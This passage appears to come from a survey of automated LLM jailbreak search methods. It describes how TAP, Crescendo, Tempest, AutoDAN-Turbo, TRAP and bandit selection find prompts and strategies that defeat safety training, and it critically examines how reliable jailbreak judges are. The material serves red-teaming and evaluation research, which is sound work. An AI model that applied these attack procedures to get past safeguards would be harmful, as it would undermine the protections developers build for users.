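Off-topic prompts also tend to produce more of their kind. Mehrotra's group considered whether the attacker model might learn from seeing them fail, and found the opposite: a prompt was up to 50% more likely to be off-topic if the one before it was. To see how this adds up, suppose that an on-topic prompt leads to an off-topic rewrite half the time and that an off-topic prompt does so three-quarters of the time. Without a filter, and ignoring scores, the off-topic share x settles where

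x = 0.75x + 0.5(1 − x), so x = 2/3.

With the filter, every rewrite starts from an on-topic prompt, and the share stays at one half.

The result without branching is harder to interpret. A single chain sends far fewer queries than a tree, so the researchers repeated it 40 times per request and counted a success if any repetition worked. Yet the average was only 33.1 queries per request. By the same arithmetic as before, the failed requests averaged at most 63 queries over 40 repetitions, or fewer than two per repetition. Most chains must have ended almost at once, probably because a single off-topic rewrite ends an unbranched chain, whereas a tree can continue from the rewrite's siblings. The 48% is therefore close to the success rate of repeated first drafts, and also to PAIR's 44%. The experiment shows that TAP needs branching, but it doesn't separate the benefit of having alternatives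 from the benefit of being able to revise at all.

TAP's gains on this target do not seem to have depended on the judge telling near misses from clear failures. With yes-or-no scores, step 4 cannot rank the replies, so it chooses which ten prompts to keep arbitrarily. The success rate was still 86%, no worse than with scores from 1 to 10. Many of these searches ended within the first two levels, where step 4 discards at most six prompts, so ranking had little chance to make a difference. It could matter more on a harder target.

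### One tree for each persona

TAP's branches all start from the same instructions to the attacker model, which limits their variety. Morasso and colleagues gave each tree a different starting point. In their method, PCAP, a language model invents several personas, such as a student or a specialist in some field, and another restates the request as each persona might put it. The attacker model also receives short descriptions of a few strategies, meaning general ways of framing a request. PCAP then runs a TAP search for each persona in parallel until one succeeds or all reach the maximum depth.

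The target was GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers used 50 AdvBench requests, six personas with two strategies each, and five attacker models. Plain TAP succeeded on 41% to 94% of the requests, depending on the attacker model, while PCAP succeeded on 97% to 100%. PCAP also sent more queries, averaging 88 to 169 per request compared with 30 to 69 for TAP. The target model also served as the judge, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with those of the one person who checked a sample.

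Six trees should succeed more often than one even if the personas have no effect. With Llama 3.3 as the attacker model, plain TAP succeeded on 57.7% of requests. If each further run had the same independent chance on every request, six runs would succeed on about 99% of them (1 − 0.423^6). The true figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others, but the researchers compared PCAP's efficiency with a projection of repeated TAP runs, not actual ones.

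The PCAP ablation is more informative. With Llama 3.3, PCAP gained 39.6 percentage points over TAP, and adding only the strategy descriptions to TAP produced 34.7 points of that gain. Personas mainly increased the number of different successful prompts, by 1.42 per request. That helps a developer who wants many examples of a model's failures to train on, but it helps less with finding the first one.

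More trees also give diminishing returns when the attacker model produces little variety. Morasso's group added a pruning step that discards candidates too similar in meaning to others. It removed 35% to 44% of candidates at each level, so even with six personas a large share of the prompts were near-duplicates. With Llama 3.3 as the attacker, the extra pruning cut queries by about a third and lowered the success rate only from 97% to 95%. With Granite 3.3, a smaller model, success fell from 99% to 87%. Plain TAP had reached 89% with Granite, using fewer than half as many queries.

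### Trees of conversations

A node can also hold a whole conversation instead of a single prompt, so the target's next reply depends on its earlier ones.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, automated a method of this kind called Crescendo, which approaches the request over several turns, with up to ten rounds per run. If the target refuses a message, the program deletes that message from the target's conversation and tries a different one, while the attacker model keeps a record of the refusal. The program therefore follows one path through the tree, and after a refusal it steps back to the parent and tries another child. Beam search would instead try several children at once and never step back.

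Crescendo and PAIR each had ten runs per request, with GPT-4 as the attacker model. On 50 AdvBench requests against GPT-4, an average of 56.2% of Crescendo's runs succeeded, compared with 40.0% of PAIR's. At least one of the ten runs succeeded on 98% of requests for Crescendo and 76% for PAIR. The two methods may have used different numbers of queries per run. When Panfilov and colleagues gave Crescendo 24 queries and PAIR and TAP 25 each, Crescendo did worse than both overall, although it did better on some of the more resistant targets. They attribute its original success to GPT-4's strength as an attacker. Crescendo and TAP remain in use, and *AMT-X* (2026) notes that open-source testing tools such as PyRIT and garak include attacks of this kind.

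Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Tempest*, combined conversations with beam search. (A footnote credits an AI system with the paper's main intellectual contribution.) At each turn, the attacker model writes several possible next messages for every open conversation, and the judge scores each reply from 0, for a refusal, to 10, for a full answer. The program ranks conversations by the running total

Γ = γ_1 + γ_2 + … + γ_t,

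where γ_t is the score of the reply at turn t, and keeps those with the highest totals. A conversation with scores of 3, 3 and 3 therefore ranks above one with 0, 0 and 6, even though the latest reply in the second is more complete. The attacker model also receives partial answers from other branches, which TAP keeps separate.

Tempest was tested on the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours with conversations of at most five turns. Its success rate against GPT-4 rose from 41% with one branch to 97% with five. Much of this increase may come from the additional queries, since Tempest's successful searches used 48 on average. GOAT, an earlier method that holds a single conversation without branching, rose from 47% with one attempt to 88% with ten attempts and 60 queries. The fairer comparison is therefore 97% against 88%, a modest advantage for the tree. The Tempest paper also defines success inconsistently.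 One passage requires a score of 10 on a single reply, while another also accepts a high enough running total.

Beam search judges a conversation by the replies so far, which penalises an opening that would pay off only later. Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games, tries to look ahead. *LLaVAShield* (2025) applies it to conversations that include images, in four steps:

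- **Selection:** starting at the root, the program follows promising branches down to a conversation that it has not fully explored.
- **Expansion:** it adds a new message and gets the target's reply.
- **Simulation:** it continues the conversation for up to k more turns and converts the last reply's score s, from 1 to 5, into a value z = (s − 1)/4.
- **Backpropagation:** it passes z back up to every earlier point in the conversation, which changes where the next selection will go.

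For example, a final score of 4 gives z = 0.75 and makes the program more likely to return to that branch. Unlike a beam search, the program can return to an opening it had passed over, but each look ahead requires up to k extra queries.

RedTreez, part of the *RedTWIZ* (2025) system, also passes results up the tree, but its branches are sequences of strategies and the target's reactions to them. It sorts the target's replies into a fixed set of labels, so searches for different requests can share one tree. It can then use the success rates of sequences on earlier requests to choose which to try on the next, whereas TAP carries nothing over between requests.

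A tree can also be used to train the attacker model. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, grew trees of conversations with four branches at each turn and up to five turns. Their program deleted badly formatted and off-topic branches, then kept a random selection of the rest to limit the tree's width. Reinforcement learning rewarded the attacker model for conversations that succeeded. The thousands of queries this training required all went to one small model that the researchers ran themselves. In testing, the attacker model held a single conversation of up to five turns, without branching. It succeeded on an average of 81.5% of 200 HarmBench requests across twelve models from 2024 and 2025, far more than TAP did in the same tests.

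## Searching over strategies instead of wordings

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with every new request. If TAP takes 60 queries to find a framing that works for one request, it may take another 60 to find the same framing for the next. A search over strategies avoids this by keeping a record from one request to the next. The record has to hold something more general than prompts, because a prompt written for one request is no use for another.

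### Strategies, templates and prompts

A strategy is a general way of framing a request that does not depend on the request itself. A template is a wording of a strategy with a gap for the request. A prompt is the finished text that the target receives. Against the publisher's chatbot, one strategy would be to ask about a consequence of the ending instead of the ending itself. A template for it is "Which characters in [title] do not return in the sequel?", and filling in a title gives a prompt. A strategy has many possible templates, and each template gives one prompt per novel.

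Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *When LLM Meets DRL*, write a prompt p as

p = E(m, q),

where q is the question, m is the template and E inserts one into the other. They trained a small neural network to choose which of five rewriting operations, such as shortening or rephrasing, to apply to m at each step. Because q stays outside m, the program can reuse both the trained network and the templates on new questions.

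Suppose that only one of 20 strategies works on the publisher's chatbot, but it works for every novel. A search that tries them in random order without repeats needs 10.5 prompts on average. If it starts over for each of 100 novels, it needs about 1,050. If it records which strategy worked, it needs 10.5 prompts for the first novel and one for each of the other 99, or about 110 in all. The record saves prompts only if a strategy that works for one request also works for others, so it would be almost useless if each novel needed a different strategy.

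### A grid of prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) arranges prompts in a grid of ten kinds of risk by ten styles of attack. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. At each step, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style. The program drops the result if it is too similar to the original, and otherwise sends it to the target model. A judge then compares the reply with the one produced by the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful reply.

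The group argues that this design helps because a prompt that works for one kind of risk may need only small changes to work for another, so stored prompts can serve as "stepping stones". To test this, they ran one version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that only rewrote prompts within their own cells. Both did worse than the full method.

After 2,000 steps, between 92% and 98% of the prompts in the grid worked on four small open models from 2023 and 2024. These figures can't be compared with the success rates of PAIR or TAP, because the program could choose what to ask for within each kind of risk. When Samvelyan and colleagues gave the program the 100 specific requests of JailbreakBench, with Llama 2 as the target, it succeeded on 7 according to that benchmark's classifier and 41 according to Llama Guard. PAIR, with the same prompt-writing model, succeeded on 1 and 11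 respectively.

The similarity check lowers the success rate but keeps the prompts varied. Without it, 99% of the prompts in the grid worked, but many were near copies of each other. The group also trained Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 of the varied prompts. The success rate of 300 others then fell from 92% to 0.3%, although a new search against the retrained model still reached 39%. A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps several prompts in each cell instead of one.

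### A growing library

Rainbow Teaming can only use the attack styles that its designers put in the grid. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, removed this restriction by defining a strategy through its effect, as whatever raises the judge's score when someone adds it to a prompt. Their program builds a library of such strategies in four steps:

1. The attacker model writes prompts freely for 50 practice requests, and the program logs every prompt, reply and score.
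2. The program compares two logged attempts. If one scored higher, another language model describes what the better prompt did differently, and this description becomes a strategy.
3. The program files the strategy under the reply that the worse prompt received.
4. When the target later gives a similar reply, the program looks up the strategies filed under replies like it and passes on those that raised the score most.

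The program then works through the test requests and keeps adding to the library. It uses the target's reply to look up strategies that worked before against that kind of reply. Like PAIR, it has little information to guide its next attempt if the target answers every failed prompt with the same sentence.

The group compared the methods at equal budgets while the library was still growing. On Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 11.3% of requests with 10 queries per request, slightly more than PAIR (9.5%) and TAP (9.3%). With 25 queries it reached 46.0%, compared with 21.5% for PAIR and 24.4% for TAP. With 125 it reached 63.8%, while the other two had not improved. The large advantage appeared only as the library filled, as one would expect if the stored strategies were responsible.

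With the library complete, successful searches took 6.7 queries on average across eight models, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP. This average excludes the queries used to build the library, which numbered up to 50,000 per target in the run just described. Since each later success takes about 46 fewer queries, it would take about 1,100 of them to offset 50,000 queries, not counting the jailbreaks found while building the library. The program also built its library on the test requests themselves, but this seems to matter little, since success fell by less than 4% on requests that were not used to build the library.

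Liu and colleagues also took a library of 21 strategies learned against the smallest Llama 2 model and used it unchanged against six other models. With the same attacker model, success rates ranged from 32% to 48%. They describe this as strong transfer, but they did not test an empty library for comparison, so it is unclear how much the 21 strategies contributed.

*AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, searched over combinations of strategies. It started from the best few strategies in the library, added a second to each, kept the best pairs, and so on, much as TAP does with prompts. On OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, this raised the success rate from 21.2% to 33.7%. A simpler method, which wrote eight prompts from the same retrieved strategies and kept the best, reached 26.1%. But the simpler method used only eight queries per round, while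 the widest combination search, as the researchers describe it, sends at least 72 if it goes as far as pairs. On two Llama models, the combination search beat the simpler method by only two or three points.

### How TRAP chooses a strategy

A library is an unstructured collection, so success with one strategy doesn't change the prospects of similar ones. A strategy tree arranges strategies from broad families down to specific tactics, so related strategies can share results. *TreeTeaming* (2026), which targets models that accept images as well as text, grows its tree during the search. When no stored strategy is doing well enough, a language model adds a new one, under either an existing family or a new one. TRAP (Tree-Guided Reinforcement-Augmented Probing), also from 2026, keeps the tree fixed and learns only which paths to take through it.

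Before testing, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh built the tree from published jailbreaks that had already worked. They used language models to generate candidate names and groupings, which they then reviewed. The tree has 11 families and 164 leaves, with at most four choices between the root and a leaf. Each leaf is a strategy specific enough to have its own templates. For the publisher's chatbot, a path might run from "indirect questions" to "consequences of the ending", then to "later books", and finally to "who is missing from the sequel".

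At each branching point, the program faces what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. A gambler in front of several machines with unknown odds has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that may be better. TRAP keeps a number H for each branch, called its preference, and converts the preferences into probabilities with the softmax function:

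p(a) = exp(H(a)) / Σ exp(H(c)),

where the sum runs over all branches c at that point. If three branches have preferences 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are 58%, 21% and 21%. One time in ten, the program ignores the preferences and picks a branch at random, so that it never stops trying the others. It repeats the choice at each level until it reaches a leaf.

The program then fills in a template, sends the prompt and gets a score from 0 to 10 from the judge, with 7 or more counting as success. It turns the score into a reward R, with additions for early success and for improvement on earlier attempts, and deductions for refusals and off-topic replies. It compares R with a baseline B, an average of earlier rewards, and updates the preferences:

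- for the chosen branch, H(a) increases by 0.1 × (R − B) × (1 − p(a))
- for every other branch, H(c) decreases by 0.1 × (R − B) × p(c).

A reward above the baseline therefore makes the chosen branch more likely, and a reward below it makes the branch less likely. Suppose the program chose the second of the three branches and R − B was 1.5. The preference for that branch rises by 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.79, or about 0.12, and the other two preferences fall by about 0.09 and 0.03. The chance of choosing the second branch again goes from 21% to about 25%. For the same reward above the baseline, the preference for a less likely branch rises more, because the increase is multiplied by the probability that the branch would not have been chosen, which is 0.79 here.

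One attempt involves up to four choices, and TRAP does not credit them equally. The final choice of a leaf gets the full reward, and each choice above it gets 0.85 times as much as the one below. On a four-step path, the shares are

| Choice, from leaf to root | Share of the reward |
|---|---|
| "Who is missing from the sequel" | 1 |
| "Later books" | 0.85 |
| "Consequences of the ending" | 0.85² ≈ 0.72 |
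| "Indirect questions" | 0.85³ ≈ 0.61 |

A reward of 2 thus counts as 2 for the leaf and about 1.23 for the family, because a success is stronger evidence about the specific tactic than about the rest of its family.

The program keeps its preferences from one request to the next, and the part that chooses strategies does not receive the request. It therefore learns one set of preferences per target, whatever the subject. The reason to use a tree is that evidence accumulates faster near the root. With 520 requests and ten queries each, a run sends at most 5,200 prompts. That is an average of 32 for each of the 164 leaves, but 473 for each of the 11 families. A leaf that the program has never tried can still benefit from successes elsewhere in its family.

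TRAP writes the prompt in a separate step. It can blend the chosen template with a similar prompt from a memory of past successes, and it uses an attacker model when progress stalls. The memory starts with public jailbreaks, successful prompts from other automated methods and some prompts that people wrote by hand.

### What TRAP achieved

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh ran TRAP on all 520 AdvBench requests, with at most ten queries for each, and compared it with four other methods, including PAIR and TAP.

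| Target | PAIR | TAP | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 31.9% | 94.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.3% | 13.3% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.7% | 7.3% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.7% | 25.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.8% | 17.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 4.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

TRAP's lead is very large on six of the seven models, but the table is not a controlled comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which attack is better rest on success rates that are not meaningfully comparable, and several of its concerns apply here.

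The unequal query budgets probably worked against TRAP, since PAIR and TAP ran with the settings from their original papers, which allow far more than ten queries. Other differences worked in its favour. TRAP could draw on earlier successes, including those of other methods, without counting the queries that produced them towards its ten. It also kept its preferences from one request to the next, while PAIR and TAP started each request afresh. The two researchers designed TRAP's reward around the same judge that decided success, and the ranking of the methods changed when they tried other judges. PAIR also scored lower than in other groups' tests, including one by Tan and colleagues that counted only its first ten queries.

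The 0% on GPT-OSS 120B, where all five methods failed on every request, needs the same caution. It probably reflects this particular combination of judge, attacker model and prompts as well as the target's safety training, because plain TAP often succeeded against the same model in the experiments by Morasso and colleagues. The target was its own judge in those experiments, so some of the successes may be doubtful, but probably not all of them.

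Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh tested how much the seeded memory contributed to TRAP's success by running variants of TRAP on 52 of the requests. Across the six models on which any search succeeded, this gave 312 combinations of request and model. TRAP succeeded on 261 of them with a read-only memory and on 234 with no memory, so the memory cannot explain most of its lead over PAIR and TAP. Of the 27 extra successes with memory, 20 were on GPT-4o mini.

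The main version of TRAP, which also adds its own new successes to the memory, succeeded on only 243. Storing new prompts during the search therefore did not help on this test, and may have hurt. Some of the difference could be due to chance, since GPT-4o mini's success rate in three repeated runs on 30 requests was 43% twice and 53% once.

### Does the tree help?

TRAP's distinctive claim is that arranging strategies in a tree improves the search. The controlled test used a smaller set of 36 leaves and compared a tree that grouped them into six families with a flat list, where a single softmax choice was made among all 36. Both used the same read-only memory and the same 52 requests, so each request accounts for 1.9 percentage points.

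| Target | Tree | Flat list | Difference in requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 94.2% | 92.3% | +1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73.1% | 71.2% | +1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 92.3% | 84.6% | +4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.1% | 96.2% | +1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.4% | 38.5% | +1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 80.8% | −2 |

Over all six models, the tree succeeded on 247 of 312 requests and the flat list on 241. Identical runs can differ by three requests in 30, so a difference of six in 312 is no reason to prefer the tree. The two researchers count the results as evidence for the hierarchy because the tree did at least as well on five of the six models, but four of the five gains are a single request each, and the tree did worse on the sixth model.

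The test gave the tree little chance to help, so the result is no reason to dismiss it either. Sharing evidence matters most when there are many leaves and few attempts at each, and this test had only 36 leaves. On the easier targets, most searches must have ended within a few queries, leaving little to learn from. Comparing the tree with a flat list of all 164 leaves, on all 520 requests, would be a much better test.

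TRAP also lacks a more basic comparison with a version that picks strategies at random, so its results don't show how much the learned preferences contribute, with or without a tree. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026) made this comparison for a search that combines strategies across text and images. Random choice succeeded on 94% of requests with an average of 3.2 queries, while a planner that adapted its choices succeeded on 100% with an average of 1.9. If TRAP behaves similarly, its high success rates may come mostly from starting with good known strategies, and learning may mainly reduce the number of queries.

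### When the best strategy depends on the target

TRAP learned very different preferences for different targets. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh ranked the eight most-used families by how well they worked on each model, and a family that came first on one model could come last on another. The rankings are rough because TRAP tried promising families more often, which left less evidence about the rest.

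If these results are even approximately right, no single order of trying strategies is best for every model, and a search tuned on one model will waste queries on another. A developer who tests a new model only against the strategies that defeated the previous one may get a reassuring result even though a different family of strategies works well. Explaining why models have such different gaps requires understanding how their training generalises.

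Bandit selection is a simpler way of adapting to the target. It uses no tree and writes no new jailbreaks, but learns which of the existing ones to use. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, asked whether someone without expertise could pick a good jailbreak from the many already published. They collected 70 and tested them on 15 open-weight models. For each of 9,036 training requests, the program tries one jailbreak, observes only whether it worked, and adjusts its probabilities. Trying all 70 on every request would take 632,520 queries. The researchers measure what the shortcut costs as regret:

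regret = success rate of the single best jailbreak, known in hindsight − success rate of the learned choice.

For suitable algorithms, theory guarantees that average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of training requests grows.

Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far, was the best algorithm in most of their tests. On 1,239 new requests, with one jailbreak per request, it beat random choice by 37 percentage points. Allowing five different jailbreaks per request raised the average success rate over the 15 models to as much as 97%.

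That 97% is less impressive than it looks, because about 44% of the test requests succeeded without a jailbreak. Many of them are technical questions whose harmful purpose is not obvious, and AdvBench's blunt instructions would probably have succeeded less often. A poor jailbreak can be worse than none. When Shukla and colleagues left only the ten weakest jailbreaks in the collection, choosing among them at random succeeded about 20% of the time. The better algorithms succeeded at least 50% of the time with the same ten, which is not much better than making the requests without a jailbreak.

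Learning mattered most on models with unusual weak points. On the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, one of the jailbreaks that worked best across the 15 models succeeded on 6% of requests, while Thompson sampling found others that raised the rate to 49%. The method also worked on the 120-billion-parameter version, which is further reason to doubt that TRAP's 0% shows immunity. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different requests and judges.

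The learning phase takes a lot of resources, but the bandit algorithms did much worse without it. An attacker could run it on a model other than the target, with mixed results. Preferences learned on a 12-billion-parameter model gave an attack success rate of 87% on a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family, compared with 89% when they were learned on the larger model directly. Preferences learned on a small open model gave only 21% on a commercial model from a different company.

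All strategy searches assume that what works for one request will work for others, and these experiments also test that assumption most directly. Shukla and colleagues divided their requests into six subject areas, trained on five and tested on the sixth. Average success changed by at most about six percentage points, so the learned preferences evidently depended much more on the target than on the subject. Algorithms that used the content of each request generally did worse than Thompson sampling, which ignored it. The researchers are not sure why, but suspect that their numerical summaries of the requests were part of the reason.

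## How a judge decides what counts as a success

In most of the searches described so far, the judge both steers the search and measures its success. Its scores determine when PAIR stops, which prompts TAP keeps and which strategies TRAP comes to favor. The published success rate then counts the replies that the judge accepted.

Using the same judge to end the search and to confirm its success invites error, because a search finds whatever the judge rewards, including replies it accepts by mistake. Suppose the publisher's judge wrongly accepts any reply that contains a character's full name. Sooner or later the chatbot will name the victim, and the judge will end the search and record a jailbreak. A different judge might have rejected that reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for success that comes from a judge's errors. It can happen when a method optimises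 its prompts against the judge's score, or when the method collects many replies and keeps the highest-scoring one.

### Not refusing, staying on topic and being useful

Judges also disagree because researchers mean different things by success. The loosest definition is that the model did not refuse. A stricter one is that the reply addresses the request, and the strictest is that it would really help someone do what they asked about. Five possible replies to a question about the murderer's name show how these definitions differ:

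| Reply | Not a refusal | On topic | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss endings." | no | no | no |
| "Detective novels became popular in the 1920s." | yes | no | no |
| "It was someone the victim trusted." | yes | yes | hardly |
| "It was Dr Marsh, who switched the medicine." (false) | yes | yes | no |
| "It was the gardener." (true) | yes | yes | yes |

The false answer about Dr Marsh is the hardest to judge. It is fluent, specific and confident, and only someone who has read the novel can tell that it is wrong. It counts as a success if the aim is to test safety training, because the chatbot tried to reveal the ending, but not if the aim is to find out whether the secret got out.

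Even human labels differ on whether a reply must be usable to count as harmful. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated how far the model complied, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, who developed TRAP, asked their labellers whether the reply delivered what the request sought "in usable form". A judge that agrees well with one set of labels may therefore agree poorly with the other.

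### How well judges agree with people

Before choosing a judge for PAIR, Chao and colleagues collected 100 pairs of prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks. Three experts labelled each pair, and the researchers compared six automated judges with the majority verdict. GPT-4 matched that verdict in 88% of cases. It wrongly classed 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks (false positives) and missed 7% of the actual jailbreaks. Llama Guard matched the verdict in only 76% of cases and missed 47% of the jailbreaks, but its false-positive rate was 7%. A simple rule based on refusal phrases matched it in 80% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 23%.

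That low rate was the main reason why Chao's group chose Llama Guard, although they also wanted a judge that other researchers could run. The choice makes a large difference. On a set of replies of which half are jailbreaks, these error rates imply that GPT-4 would report

0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 16% = 54.5%,

while Llama Guard would report 0.5 × 53% + 0.5 × 7% = 30%. The rates themselves are rough. With about 50 harmless replies in the sample, the difference between 16% and 7% comes down to four or five replies.

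Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh made a similar check in 2026. Three people labelled a set of replies without seeing the automated verdicts, and nine automated judges assessed the same set. They measured agreement by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of jailbreaks and the share of failed attempts that a judge labels correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

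| Judge | Replies called jailbroken | Balanced accuracy | Jailbreaks missed | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | 45.8% | – | – | – |
| Refusal-keyword rule | 79.2% | 0.64 | 5% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.3% | 0.73 | 2% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 0.92 | 11% | 5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 41.7% | 0.92 | 13% | 3% |
| PAIR's judge | 34.2% | 0.82 | 31% | 5% |
| TRAP's own judge | 32.5% | 0.74 | 42% | 11% |
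| TAP's judge | 29.2% | 0.80 | 38% | 2% |
| Judge of another rival method | 23.3% | 0.74 | 51% | 2% |

The ninth judge, Claude Opus 5, declined to classify many of the replies, so it has no accuracy figure.

Llama Guard was one of the more cautious judges in the PAIR check, but here it counted half of the failures as successes. The two tests used different versions of Llama Guard, different instructions and different replies, so a judge's accuracy in one experiment is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. The judges of PAIR and TAP used the same model with the same instructions, yet they counted different shares of the replies as successes. PAIR's judge scored one reply 10, and TAP's judge scored the same reply 1.

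The attack methods' ranking also changed with the judge. TRAP came first under its own judge, but no method came first under all nine. One reason is that TRAP's judge also checks the prompt and lowers the score if the prompt has a certain format, however complete the reply is. One of TRAP's rivals writes all its prompts in that format, and its success rate was at most 1% on every model. In a worked example, TRAP's judge rejected a reply to one of this rival's prompts, but seven of the other eight judges accepted it.

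Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger disagreement when they tested eight methods on three small open models. One method, which translates the request into another language, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to a keyword rule, but in only 4 (2.7%) according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies chosen for scoring just translated the request back into English without answering it. A third judge, a trained classifier, counted 94 successes for this method. But it counted none for another method, for which the language model counted 56, so it was not consistently stricter or more lenient than the language model.

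*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the most pessimistic of these studies. A first automated judge had rated all 6,642 of its human-labelled replies as harmful, but by the paper's counts people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. This result does not apply to replies in general, because the first judge had already misclassified every harmless reply in the set. The set fairly tests judges on the mistakes that a search is likely to select, but it is a harsh test of their accuracy on other replies.

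Newer models can also be unreliable judges. In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), GPT-5 overstated the success rate by 25 percentage points relative to human judges, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet overstated it by 15. The sample had only 20 replies, so these differences amount to five and three replies. The automated judges mostly agreed with one another, which shows that several judges can share a mistake.

### How false positives add up

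These error rates apply to single replies, but a search gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of failed replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K tries is

1 − (1 − f)^K.

If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, a search that uses PAIR's limit of 90 queries and never finds a jailbreak would still have a reported success rate of about 60% (1 − 0.99^90). With TRAP's limit of ten queries, the rate would be about 10%, so the method with more queries would look better even if neither had worked. To keep false successes below 1% of requests over 90 queries, the judge could wrongly accept only about one failed reply in 9,000.

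Real mistakes are not independent. With Llama Guard's measured rate of 7%, the formula predicts a false success on 99.9% of requests. Yet when PAIR sent 9,000 prompts to Claude 2.1, Llama Guard counted none of the replies as a success. The judge evidently classifies flat refusals correctly, and its mistakes are concentrated among ambiguous replies. False successes are therefore more likely when a target often gives vague, confused or half-compliant answers.

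Nguyen's group had Llama 2 answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. Every request had at least one answer that passed the keyword rule, and 80% had at least one that passed the trained classifier. The figure was 50% with the detailed scoring instructions and about 42% by one author's informal reading. Some of the accepted answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that the judge's mistakes accounted for an unusually large share of the apparent successes of a method that tries up to 10,000 variations per request.

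### Scoring quality as well as willingness

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a judge that gives little credit to a reply merely for not being a refusal. They had tried to reproduce a method with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and found that the full replies were mostly vague or incoherent. In their scheme, a language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

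(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

The answer "It was someone the victim trusted" might get 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing, which are rescaled to 0.25 and 0.75 and average to a score of 0.5. The scheme filters out empty answers but not convincing falsehoods, so the false answer about Dr Marsh could get 5 for both and a perfect score of 1, unless the judge happens to know the plot.

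Souly's group compared scores from nine automated judges with human scores on 1,361 replies to prompts from 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword rule scored replies 0.48 too high on average, and the judge from PAIR's original paper scored them 0.15 too high. The average scores from StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier each differed from the human average by about 0.01. The keyword rule also tended to rank the methods in the opposite order from people, with a correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

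The researchers think this happens because many jailbreaks make a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well. To test this, they sent the jailbreak prompts to a model without safety training, which was already willing to answer. They also applied the jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions and gave these to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

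### The jailbreak tax

It is hard to measure this loss on harmful requests, because few people can tell whether a dangerous instruction would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers instead. They made models refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice biology, jailbroke them and marked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as

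(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before,

where "before" refers to the model without the added refusals, and "after" covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

The largest loss of accuracy was 92%. Llama 3.1 70B originally answered 94% of school mathematics questions correctly, and PAIR reduced that by up to 91%, to about 8%. In another test, the researchers reworded mathematics questions with alarming terms so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would make it refuse them. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of these questions, but the jailbreaks tested lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

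These wrong answers can look convincing. In one example, the model was asked to compare two workers' earnings. It explained its calculation in detail but gave a difference of 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20. A judge that looked only for specific, confident prose would have accepted this answer.

Methods with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts, so neither measure can replace the other. Some jailbreaks reduce accuracy very little, which suggests that the larger losses with other methods come from the jailbreak and not from training the model to refuse. PAIR and TAP may do badly on mathematics partly because rewriting a question can change a number or condition that the answer depends on.

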